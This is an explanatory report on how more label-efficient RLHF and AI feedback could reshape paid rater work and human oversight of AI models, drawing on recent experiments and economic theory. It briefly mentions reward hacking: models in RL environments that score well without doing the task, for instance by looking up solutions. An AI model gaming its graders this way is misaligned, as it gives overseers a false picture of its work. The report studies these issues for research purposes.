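# How cheaper human feedback would change the annotation workforce and the quality of AI oversight

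## How AI developers buy and use human judgement

AI developers use human feedback, meaning people's judgements of a model's outputs, to train or check the model. People paid to give this feedback are called raters. Companies hire generalist raters without requiring specialist credentials, and hire expert raters, such as doctors, lawyers or chemists, for their knowledge of the field they judge. A label is one recorded judgement about an output, such as which of two answers is better.

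The best-known use of labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that labellers prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success. He treats it as one of several stages of post-training, the work that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. RLHF suits problems where nobody can define exactly what a good answer is, because people can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can produce a good one.

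Researchers have recently reported ways to get the same training result from far fewer labels. If those methods work as well with real raters, developers will have to decide how to use the money they save.

### One turn of the RLHF loop

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. The model writes two answers, one recommending cool running water and the other recommending ice. A rater reads both and picks the first, and that choice is one label. The rater only has to pick the better answer, which may still be incorrect. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but they often reduce the rating to a simple choice between the two answers before training on it.

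The developer then fits a reward model to many such choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives each answer a single score. If two answers have scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, it gives a probability of about 73% that a rater will prefer the first. Developers fit the model by adjusting it until it gives high probabilities to the choices raters actually made. After training on enough labels, it can score answers that no rater has read.

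In the last step, the developer uses those scores to update the language model itself. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of label savings, uses a simple version of the rule, subtracting one half from the predicted probability to get a signal. The cool-water answer in the example gets +0.23 and the ice answer gets −0.23, so the update makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely. A penalty stops each update from moving the model too far from its own recent versions. The updated model then answers new prompts, and the loop can start again.

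The reward model applies each human choice across a great deal of training, so it spreads raters' mistakes too. If most raters happened to prefer ice, the reward model would pass that preference on. Labels also become less useful over time. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, since different models write differently. A developer therefore cannot buy one large stock of comparisons and use it for years.

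### What raters make besides labels

Besides comparing answers, raters write example answers, which developers use to show a model what a reply should look like before RLHF begins. People used to write most of these examples, but according to Lambert, stronger models now produce better ones than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some of its ten criteria are hard rules that require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are looser principles, such as clear organisation. Other rubrics attach a weight to each criterion and subtract points for common mistakes. Experts write many rubrics, but a developer can also ask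 a model to draft them.

Developers also buy tasks for reinforcement learning (RL) environments, simulated workplaces in which a model practises and receives a score. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around this business for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an imitation Airbnb site where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. A grader checks the final answer. Someone has to invent the task and make sure the grader rewards the right thing. Mechanize, a company that does this work, combines automatic tests with a rubric listing what a grading model should look for. Mechanize warns that a first attempt at a grader is rarely good enough. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, for instance by looking up the solution.

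The number of labels is a poor measure of all this work, because some of what developers buy can be reused. A label settles one comparison, but developers can use a rubric to grade every answer a model gives to its prompt, and a task in an RL environment to score thousands of attempts. Tasks become less useful as the model gets good at them, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. So a method that needs a tenth of the comparisons saves nothing directly on rubrics or tasks, and a developer that spends mainly on those will notice the saving much less.

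### From developer to rater and back

A developer whose model is weak at chemistry could hire chemists directly, but developers often use a data vendor, a company that recruits raters and sells their output to AI developers. Tara Milutis, in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as such middlemen, with OpenAI and Meta among their clients.

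The developer and the vendor first agree on a contract and detailed instructions. Lambert reports that a small contract for preference data might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The early batches are partly for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of them than of later ones. Its researchers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

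The vendor recruits the raters. One vendor, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In its job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor offers independent contractors 10 to 20 hours a week writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials for an unnamed "leading AI lab". Applicants talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a short paid assessment. Mercor reserves the right to end the project early.

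The journalist Josh Dzieza follows one such rater in a feature that Longreads excerpted. Katya, a pseudonym, had been a freelance journalist and then moved into content marketing, where AI had taken over much of the work. On her first Mercor project, she and hundreds of others wrote prompts that a user might give a chatbot, along with the ideal answer to each prompt and a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. A task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose model she was helping to train; her managers spoke only of "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

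The work used skills familiar to a former journalist. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares the job to editing, since the rater judges whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

The developer pays the vendor, and the vendor pays the raters. Barber and Denain note that a vendor's price covers its quality checks and supervision as well as the tasks themselves. The developer's researchers train a model on a batch of the finished data and see how it affects the model. They may then order more, ask for something slightly different (work from organic chemists only, for example), or stop ordering. Dzieza attributes the sudden pauses in raters' work largely to this cycle. A developer that needs fewer labels can cut its order without dismissing any of its own employees.

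Developers get some feedback without using a vendor. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had been bringing substantially more of the work on RL environments in-house, which avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps training plans private. Chatbot users also supply judgements for free when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies.

### Three meanings of cheaper feedback

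"Cheaper feedback" can mean three different things. The first is higher label efficiency, which means that a training method gets more improvement from a given number of labels, so the developer needs fewer labels for the same result. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a method that used 200,000, although a large model stood in for the human raters in their experiment. The second is a lower price per label, which might come from lower pay, faster work or vendors undercutting each other. It does not change the number of labels needed. The third is AI feedback, where a model produces the judgements instead of a human rater.

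Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and one AI judgement at under a cent. A developer that bought 200,000 human labels at $5 each would spend $1 million.

| What changes | Judgements | Price of each | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200,000 | $5 | $1,000,000 |
| Label efficiency rises tenfold | 20,000 | $5 | $100,000 |
| Price falls by nine tenths | 200,000 | $0.50 | $100,000 |
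| AI feedback replaces raters | 200,000 | $0.01 | $2,000 |

The two middle changes save the same amount but affect raters differently. Under label efficiency, nine tenths of the paid work disappears, while pay per label stays the same and each remaining label has more influence on the model. Under a lower price, the number of labels may not change. If the price fell because pay fell, raters do the same work for a tenth of the money. If better tools made them faster, their hourly pay could stay the same while their hours fall.

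Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, whereas AI judgements are consistent but biased. Noise averages out over many labels, but a consistent bias remains, and training can build it into the new model.

AI feedback still involves people. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses, a model compares answers using principles that people wrote. Other developers send the hard cases to human raters and leave the rest to a model. Even the simulator that Asghari and colleagues used was trained on real human labels. In practice, developers mix these categories, so one that says its feedback has become cheaper may have done some of each.

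### Training a model and checking it

The budget above covers only training. Developers also need human judgement for oversight, in which people check what a model does. Oversight includes evaluation before release, red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour), audits, and human review of the automated monitors that run while a model is in use.

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a Guardian report on Google's raters. The newspaper observed that public attention had gone mostly to workers who label training data, while another group works day and night to check that chatbots' answers are safe and appropriate.

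RAND, an American research organisation, notes that the cost of human grading often limits the evaluation of open-ended answers, and it has tested five ways of getting models to do the grading. Lambert thinks that models can take over much of the scoring, but that people still have to create the tests and establish the correct answers used for scoring.

A training method that needs fewer labels does not reduce the need to evaluate the finished model, which gives as many answers as before, to as many users. In their experiment, Asghari and colleagues measured success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the trained model's answer beats a baseline's, over 1,000 prompts kept out of training. They judged the answers with the same simulator that had supplied the training choices. This is a sensible way to compare training methods, but it could not reveal a mistake in the simulator's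 preferences, because a model that learned the mistake would score better. Finding such a mistake would require a judgement that didn't come from the simulator.

The two uses are harder to tell apart on an invoice. Mercor's listing combines them in a single job, helping to "benchmark and improve" models. A developer can also use the same RL environment for training or testing, though training is much more common. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. A fall in spending on raters could therefore mean less redundant labelling, less checking, or both, and it is impossible to determine which from the total alone.

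### What a developer can do with the savings

Return to the developer with the $1 million budget, and suppose it now needs only 20,000 labels.

An AI developer could keep the same budget and hire fewer but more expert raters, paying $50 a label instead of $5. A physician is more likely than a generalist to know why ice is bad for a burn. But a small group of specialists would then shape the model, and it could pick up any blind spots they share.

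A developer could instead buy more feedback than it needs. It might keep buying 200,000 labels because the better method makes each one more useful, or start collecting labels in languages and professions that used to be too expensive. More people would then influence how the model behaves.

Or it could take the $900,000 and spend it on computer chips.

The developer can combine these options. It might pay generalists $100,000 for 20,000 labels on everyday conversation, pay doctors $400,000 for 8,000 labels on medical answers, and keep the remaining $500,000. It would then spend half its former budget, with four fifths of that going to experts, and its generalists would have lost most of their work. The industry as a whole could still buy more labels, because lower costs attract new developers. Lambert observes that cheap AI feedback has already allowed people who could not previously afford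 RLHF to experiment with it.

The effect on oversight depends mostly on how the developer spends the remaining $500,000. If it pays people to test the finished model, human checking grows even as the total number of paid judgements falls. If it buys chips, the model will have trained on a tenth of the everyday labels, and no more people will check it than before.

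## Experiments on how few labels training needs

The tenfold saving in that budget comes from a single experiment. Asghari and colleagues trained one language model in four ways, using labels from a simulated rater, and counted the labels each way needed. They measured that their best method matched the plainest one with less than a tenth of the labels. By extending a curve far past the data, they also projected a thousandfold saving, with a million labels being as effective as a billion.

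### Google DeepMind's experiment

The researchers started from Gemma, a Google language model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Gemma had already learned from example answers but had not been through RLHF. They took 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, mathematics, summarising and similar tasks from a collection that Google routinely uses for post-training, and set aside 1,000 more for tuning the methods. Gemma answered the training prompts in batches of 64, and the simulated rater chose once between two answers to each prompt.

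The methods differ in how often the model learns from the labels and in which two answers the rater compares.

| Method | When the language model learns | What the rater compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Once, after all the labels are in | Two answers from the original model |
| Periodic RLHF | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels), from scratch | Two answers from the latest retrained model |
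| Online RLHF | After every batch of 64 labels | Two random answers out of 16 from the current model |
| Information-directed exploration | After every batch of 64 labels | The two answers out of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

In offline RLHF, every label is for an answer the original model wrote, so the labels become outdated as the model changes. Periodic RLHF collects new labels on newer answers but requires a full retraining each time. Online RLHF slightly adjusts both the reward model and the language model after each batch, so it never has to retrain from scratch.

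However, models trained online were known to improve for a while and then collapse. A developer can go back to an earlier version or slow the training down, but both remedies reduce performance. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. In the burn example, a nudge of 0.02 would turn the signals of +0.23 and −0.23 into +0.25 and −0.21, so training would reinforce good answers slightly more strongly than it discouraged bad ones. With the nudge, the model did not collapse. The researchers do not explain why the nudge works or give its size, and they write that they did not intend to publish enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

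Information-directed exploration adds a way to choose which pair of answers the rater compares. It attaches an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicts the rater's choice. The networks learn from the same labels but start from different random values. Their predictions are close together when the labels already cover similar comparisons, and vary more when they don't. Sixteen answers can form 120 pairs, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair for which the predictions vary most. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

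In one example, the task is to say whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least scatter was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between them would teach the model almost nothing. The pair with the most scatter was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice shows which reading of the comment the rater prefers.

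The online methods also get more training out of each label. For every 64 prompts that go to the rater, the language model trains on another 64 that no rater sees, using the reward model's estimates of which answers are best and worst.

All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration did best. The tenfold gain is relative to offline RLHF, which never collects labels on the improved model's answers. A developer that already collects fresh labels as its model improves has part of this gain, so switching would reduce the labels it needs by less than 90%.

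### From 200,000 labels to a billion

To project further, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b).

Here n is the number of labels and w is the win rate against the original model. The constants a and b come from the data and differ between methods. When n equals a, the trained model wins half of its comparisons with the original. The constant b sets how quickly the losses shrink as n grows. If b were 0.3, every tenfold increase in labels would cut the losses roughly in half, so a model that lost 30% of comparisons after 20,000 labels would lose about 15% after 200,000.

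The projected saving depends on the ratio between the two methods' values of b. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ belongs to information-directed exploration and b₂ to offline RLHF. The researchers do not state either value, but their headline figures imply a ratio of about 2.2, because the saving grows from tenfold to 1,000-fold as n grows from 20,000 to a million labels. With the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, the saving at a million would be 500-fold if the ratio were 2 and about 70-fold if it were 1.5. A modest error in the slope of either curve would therefore change the projected saving greatly.

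The extrapolation also reaches a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment, and nobody has trained a model on anything close to that many to see whether the offline curve holds. The win rate probably can't keep climbing towards 100%, though the formula assumes it does. When the original model already answers a multiple-choice question correctly and concisely, the trained model can do little better than tie, and enough such prompts would keep the average below 100%. Once either curve flattens, the ratio between them is no longer very meaningful.

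This experiment showed a tenfold saving. The thousandfold saving is a hypothesis, so forecasts of budgets or jobs shouldn't rely on it.

### The simulated rater

The rater in the experiment was a reward model that Google built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than Gemma. The reward model turned its scores into a probability with the formula given earlier and chose at random with that probability, so its choices were somewhat noisy, as people's are. Asghari and colleagues argue that the difference in size makes its choices complex enough that the results are likely to carry over to people.

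That is a fair answer to the worry that the simulated preferences were too simple, but the simulator still makes its choices by exactly the formula that the reward model assumes in training. Real raters may not follow that formula. Two physicians can disagree about a treatment for reasons that a single score doesn't capture, and one rater may judge differently at the end of a long shift. The simulator also represents one rater with one set of preferences, whereas a vendor may put hundreds of people on a project. An algorithm that looks for uncertain comparisons could send them the questions they disagree on, which more labels won't settle.

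The timing of the raters' work would change too. The simulator answers at once, so the algorithm can adjust the model after every 64 choices. Collecting 20,000 labels that way takes 313 rounds, and with human raters, training would pause in each round until they answered. If a vendor delivered labels once a week, this would take six years. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a mostly theoretical paper on reinforcement learning in general, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) call it impractical to need human feedback in every round. They propose collecting comparisons in larger batches that many people can answer in parallel. Without such batches, a developer that wanted the full saving from online training would have to keep raters on call, a different kind of job from the stop-and-start projects vendors now offer.

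The tasks were also narrow, each with one prompt and one answer. Asghari and colleagues list longer conversations and AI agents as future work. They measured only the win rate and did not test whether the model had become safer or more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication with real raters.

### Other attempts to choose better comparisons

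According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier studies of similar methods reported savings of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, already used an ensemble-like network to find informative comparisons, but it improved only the reward model, not the language model.

Later work has mostly found gains smaller than tenfold, and sometimes none. Much of it uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) added a bonus to online DPO that steers training towards kinds of answer that earlier comparisons had covered poorly. After three rounds, the resulting model won 74.1% of comparisons on prompts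 like those in training, against 72.5% for plain online DPO. On a more general set of prompts, the figures were 92.8% and 91.2%. A reward model again took the place of human raters. These gains are too small to justify reorganising a workforce.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting training pairs with an algorithm gave no consistent advantage in win rate over choosing them at random. The experiments used online DPO on models of up to seven billion parameters. The algorithm first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the widest gap in estimated quality. This made each round take about 20 times as long. The one clear benefit was for a small Gemma model, which lost much of its general ability in some runs with random pairs but not with selected ones.

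Oh and colleagues also show why counting the labels needed to reach a given win rate can mislead. When a weak model acted as judge, some trained models won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by more than ten points. Judged by win rate alone, those runs would seem to have used their labels very efficiently.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports contrary evidence. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gathered answers to each prompt from 30 openly available models and used a large model as the rater. They then paired an answer whose estimated score was high with one whose score was low. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone, which is similar to Google DeepMind's rule, did worse than choosing at random.

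Both teams tried pairs of answers with a wide quality gap but got opposite results, most likely because their answers came from different sources. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some very good answers and some very bad ones, while sixteen answers from one model are much more alike, so wide gaps are harder to find. The negative result is more relevant to a company improving its own model with fresh answers, because those answers also come from a single model.

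Melikidze and colleagues also found that the saving depends on what the labels are for. When they used the labels to train a reward model, they needed about 40,000 to match the full set, a saving of only a third. Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results without a reward model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so findings about it, including large savings, neither refute nor confirm theirs.

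Clever selection can fail partly because many exploration methods favour answers that might be very good. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that some of these methods can keep making useless comparisons for an extremely long time. Suppose the model is unsure whether ice or butter might be a better burn treatment than cool water. It gives those two answers more weight, so the rater keeps comparing them with each other, and the labels never show whether either is better than cool water. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current model with one from the previous version, but they prove the benefits only in a simplified mathematical setting.

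Some subjects may also need far more labels than others. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* shows that earlier online methods can need exponentially more labels as the range of reward scores grows. The problem is worst when one answer is strongly preferred over another, as with questions that have one correct answer. The paper proposes a method for which the number of labels grows much more slowly.

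These experiments support collecting labels on the current model's answers more strongly than they support any particular rule for choosing which of those answers to label. A developer could reasonably expect online training to save some labels, but it should test a selection rule on its own model before ordering 90% fewer.

### A few hundred expert labels

Another way to save money is to replace many cheap labels with a few careful ones. The best-known example comes from Google Research's work on recognising unsafe advertisements, published in August 2025. According to a summary of *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), the researchers replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 from experts. In each of five or six rounds, the experts labelled examples close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable, where the model had most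 trouble. A model with 3.25 billion parameters then agreed with experts 55% to 65% better than one trained on the crowd's labels.

The reduction in that comparison is about 220- to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title is the largest Google reports from its production systems, where it says quality stayed the same or improved.

Unlike the exploration experiments, this experiment used human labels. It is the clearest case so far of a developer getting a better result from fewer, more expert raters. Even if each expert label cost ten times as much as a crowd label, 450 expert labels would cost less than a twentieth as much as 100,000 crowd labels, and the crowd workers would have no work left on the task.

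But the researchers changed both the people and the selection of examples, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. They measured agreement with experts, which favours a model that experts trained. An advertisement classifier also has a much simpler job than a chatbot. It sorts items into a few categories under a written policy, and a few hundred examples near the boundary can be enough to locate it. A chatbot has to answer whatever its users might ask, and no single boundary separates good answers from bad ones across all those questions.

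### Letting models label the easy cases

A developer can also keep the number of labels high and have a model produce most of them. Constitutional AI used this approach, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in 2022, and by 2023 researchers were comparing it directly with RLHF. Melikidze and colleagues list several open models, including Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2, whose developers trained them on preferences judged by other models, so that step of training already required no human raters.

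Some developers also do without the judge. They take one answer from a large model and one from a small model of the same family, and assume that the large model's answer is better. Melikidze and colleagues tested this method with two models from the Qwen family, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Under DPO, it beat every other method they tried on average, without using any labels. It did badly when they used the pairs to train a reward model, where random pairs with real judgements improved the score nearly three times as much. It also did much worse under two other training methods. The method can't reveal the large model's mistakes, because the large model's answer is always assumed to be better.

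Most developers who still want human judgement therefore need a way to choose which cases to send to human raters. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble to do this. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 answers, and each member of the ensemble picks the one it rates best. The prompt goes to a human rater if the picks differ widely, and the ensemble supplies the label if they mostly agree. The language model learns from both kinds of label, but the ensemble learns only from the human ones, because otherwise it would train on its own mistakes.

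On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this method needed 18,300 labels to reach a win rate of 44.4%, corrected for answer length, on a standard test. That is about a third fewer than the 27,300 needed by the nearest rival, which was already efficient. Plain online DPO reached only 40.5% with 38,400 labels. To check that the routing was responsible, Singhal and colleagues trained a smaller model, sending the same share of prompts to the rater at random. The results were worse at every label budget. Their rater was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question, and they leave tests with people, who are inconsistent, to future work.

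*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) came closer to using real human judgement. In this method, developed at Microsoft, GPT-4o first labels every comparison in a dataset from written instructions. The researchers then train a reward model on those labels and look for labels that conflict with its scores. They reverse labels where the conflict is extreme, without human review, and send the next most doubtful cases to people. In the next round of training, they count each human label four times and drop the most doubtful AI labels. They then repeat the process.

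On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, human labels for 6% of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. These gains depended on the human labels. When Xu and colleagues ran five rounds of the same procedure without any, starting from a weaker version of GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at around 75%.

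The researchers then trained a small language model on each set of labels and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred its answers to those of a version without preference training.

| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random cases | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on selected cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
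| Human labels on every case | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the cases clearly helped, since the same number of human labels achieved much less when the cases were random. Surprisingly, using human labels for a small share of cases also beat using them for every case, but the experiment's "human" labels had been partly corrected using a model. The researchers reused labels from earlier projects and believed that many were wrong. They therefore trained a reward model on all the recorded labels and reversed the ones that conflicted with it, a quarter of the labels on conversations and a fifth of those on summaries. They treated the corrected set as the truth throughout, including whenever the method "asked a person".

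Xu and colleagues say they used corrected labels because mistakes in the recorded ones were mixed in with the difficult cases that their method selects for people, and would have spread through the later rounds. They expect raters with fewer cases to make fewer mistakes. They may be right, but the experiment didn't test this. A real developer would have no corrected set to consult, and would be paying people to judge mainly the hardest cases and counting each of their answers four times.

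## What economic theory predicts for budgets and for the choice of raters

A developer buys labels to improve a model, and improves the model to earn money from its users. Economists call this derived demand. Marshall explained it with plasterers in *Principles of Economics* (1890). People want plasterers only because they want houses, so what a builder will pay a plasterer depends on what buyers will pay for a house. Likewise, what a developer will pay raters depends on what a better model is worth.

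The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of a label falls by 1%, from $5.00 to $4.95. A developer that then buys 2% more labels has an elasticity of 2 and spends more in total, while one that buys only 0.5% more has an elasticity of 0.5 and spends less.

Higher label efficiency works like a price cut. If a model learns ten times as much from each label, the price of a given amount of learning falls by 90%. Total spending then rises only if the developer buys more than ten times as much learning as before.

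### Coal and plaster

The best-known argument that savings can backfire comes from *The Coal Question*, in which the Victorian economist Jevons argued that Britain would burn more coal as it learned to use it more efficiently. If a blast furnace needs less coal, iron-making becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better design saves. In Scotland, the coal needed to make a ton of iron had fallen by more than two-thirds, while the total coal used to make iron had grown tenfold.

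Jevons thought the same was true of labour. In his view, new machinery puts people out of work at first, but cheaper products then create so much demand that employment grows. His example was seamstresses, who he thought had often earned more since the sewing machine arrived.

Marshall's example of plasterers suggests a different outcome for raters. Plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house, so even a 50% rise would make houses only slightly more expensive and hardly reduce building. Likewise, cheaper plastering would not cause a building boom. If labels account for $1 million of the $100 million it costs to develop a model, cutting their cost by 90% makes the model 0.9% cheaper to develop. Even if the developer passed on the whole saving to customers whose demand had an elasticity of 2, it would sell only about 1.8% more.

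Selling more of an existing model also takes no more labels, whereas making more iron took more coal. And customers may not respond strongly to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, which gives access to many language models, found that demand was inelastic overall. It also found some evidence of a Jevons effect for a few very cheap, fast models, which people began using for far more tasks. Other models that cost almost nothing attracted little use because they weren't reliable enough.

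Raters therefore can't count on cheaper models to bring their work back, though more work could still come from projects that nobody could previously afford. Jevons noted that Savery's early steam engine "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". A medical chatbot in Welsh may be a similar case. Its developer would buy no labels if the project needed 200,000 at $5 each, a total of $1 million, but might find the $100,000 if it needed only 20,000.

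Developers could also buy more labels for each model to make it better. Marshall allowed for this too, observing that people are often unsure how much plasterwork is worth having in a house. A developer's budget depends greatly on whether it sees labels as a fixed requirement or as a way to get a better model.

### How far the budget falls

The following calculation is an illustration, since no developer has published the figures it needs. Take the developer that spends $1 million on 200,000 labels, and suppose its model still loses 30% of comparisons. Assume that each extra percentage point of win rate is worth the same amount of money, however high the win rate already is. The win rate follows the curve that Asghari and colleagues fitted to their results,

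w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels. Let b be 0.1, so that ten times as many labels cut the losses by about a fifth.

On this curve, one more label raises the win rate by b(1 − w)/n. The developer should keep buying until that improvement is worth only as much as the label costs. If c is the price of a label and V is the value of 100 percentage points of win rate, it stops when

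cn = Vb(1 − w).

The left side is total spending on labels. The best budget is therefore proportional to the losses that remain and to b, which measures how quickly more labels reduce those losses. If $1 million is the right budget for this developer, each percentage point must be worth about $333,000.

If every label becomes ten times as informative, a developer that only wants to match its old win rate buys 20,000 labels and saves $900,000. In general, making labels g times as informative cuts the cost of reaching a fixed target to 1/g of what it was.

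But stopping there would be a mistake. At 20,000 labels, the next label improves the model ten times as much as the last one did under the old method, and it still costs $5. The developer does best by continuing to about 162,000 labels. The additional 142,000 cost $711,000 and raise the win rate by 5.7 points, which are worth about $1.9 million. Its final bill is $811,000, only 19% lower than before. The general rule is that a gain of g multiplies the best budget by

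g^(−b/(1+b)).

The cut in spending grows with b. A tenfold gain reduces spending by 41% if b is 0.3 and by 68% if b is 1. Under these assumptions, a gain of any size reduces spending, because the elasticity, 1/(1 + b), is always below one.

If the price of a label fell by 90%, the bill would also be $811,000, but the developer would buy 1.6 million labels instead of 162,000. Raters would have eight times as much labelling to do as before the price fell.

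Studies of label savings usually assume a fixed target. For example, *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system that gives most items to models and keeps people for ambiguous ones, and compares its cost with that of fully manual labelling at the same accuracy, 88.45%. That comparison shows what a buyer could save if it wanted no further improvement. A company has little reason to buy more labels if its filter for unsafe advertisements already agrees with experts about as often as the experts agree with each other, but a company competing to have the best chatbot probably has reason to buy more.

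The calculation also gives no particular reason to spend the remaining $189,000 on oversight. Win rate doesn't reflect the mistakes that raters miss, so a developer would need another reason to pay for finding them, such as a legal duty or fear of a scandal.

### When later labels become more useful

The analysis so far has assumed that the gain is the same however many labels the developer buys. In Asghari and colleagues' projection, the gain grows with the number of labels because the new method's exponent, b₁, is about 2.2 times the old method's, b₀.

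A higher exponent makes additional labels more worthwhile, but the new method also leaves fewer losses for them to remove. The developer buys more labels than before if

b₁(1 − w₁) > b₀(1 − w₀),

where w₁ and w₀ are the new and old win rates at the number of labels it buys now. With a ratio of 2.2, it buys more as long as the new method leaves at least roughly half of the old losses.

The table shows how the number of labels would change for two possible values of b₀, if the projected gains were correct and the price of a label stayed the same.

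| Labels bought now | If b₀ is 0.1 | If b₀ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 57% more | 5% more |
| 200,000 | 26% more | 36% fewer |
| 1,000,000 | 7% more | 54% fewer |

So the developer with 200,000 labels might increase its budget by a quarter, even though it could match its old model with a tenth of the labels, or it might cut its budget by a third. The prediction changes from an increase to a cut when b₀ passes about 0.155, and Asghari and colleagues don't report b₀. If the ratio were 1.5 instead of 2.2, the 26% increase would shrink to 5%.

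*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides further evidence that better methods can make additional labels more useful. It describes a project that added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to its initial training set and got almost no improvement in its reward model. When people and models selected and checked the pairs, performance improved steadily as the data grew. A developer would therefore have had a reason to buy more pairs only if they were checked.

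Each percentage point of improvement may also become more valuable as models get better. For example, a model might make so few mistakes that an insurer will let it settle small claims, which opens a new market. In the example with b at 0.1, the value of each percentage point has to rise by only 26% to keep spending level after a uniform tenfold gain. If it rises by 50%, spending ends up 17% higher than before. If b is 0.3, the value has to double to keep spending level. The value could also fall if users stop noticing the difference between a very good answer and a slightly better one.

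Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, analyze a similar problem for computing power. They assume that each customer will pay for a language model only if it reaches a certain quality, and that a firm without competitors chooses how large a model to train. If the firm can get as much data as it wants, cheaper computing lets it train larger models profitably, and its most profitable training budget can rise. If its data are limited, cheaper computing lowers that budget, because the firm can't make good use of a larger model without more data.

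Hao and Merrill treat data as free, so their results don't apply directly to labels. But the same reasoning suggests that a developer short of chips or good prompts would keep much of what it saves on labels, because more labels alone wouldn't help it much.

The computation needed to choose the most useful labels can also use up some of the saving. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) tested a selection method on a simulated maze. The method reached 90% of the performance possible with every label, using about 30 times fewer labels than uniform selection but about 20 times as much computation. On those figures, it saves money only if uniform selection would cost at least about 20 times as much in labels as in computation. Labels at several dollars each could easily meet that condition, but AI judgements at a cent each might not.

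### AI feedback as a substitute

Marshall's rule about small costs has an exception. He wrote that the power of a group like the plasterers is "tempered by the principle of substitution", since builders can use less plaster or find someone else to apply it. A standard formula combines the two effects. If other inputs are available at a constant price, the elasticity of demand for an input is

sη + (1 − s)σ,

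where s is its share of total cost, η is the elasticity of demand for the final product, and σ measures how easily the buyer can replace it with something else. When s is 1%, almost everything depends on σ. If nothing can replace human labels, developers will buy about the same number whatever they cost. If AI feedback is a close substitute, even a small change in their relative cost could move a lot of work from one to the other.

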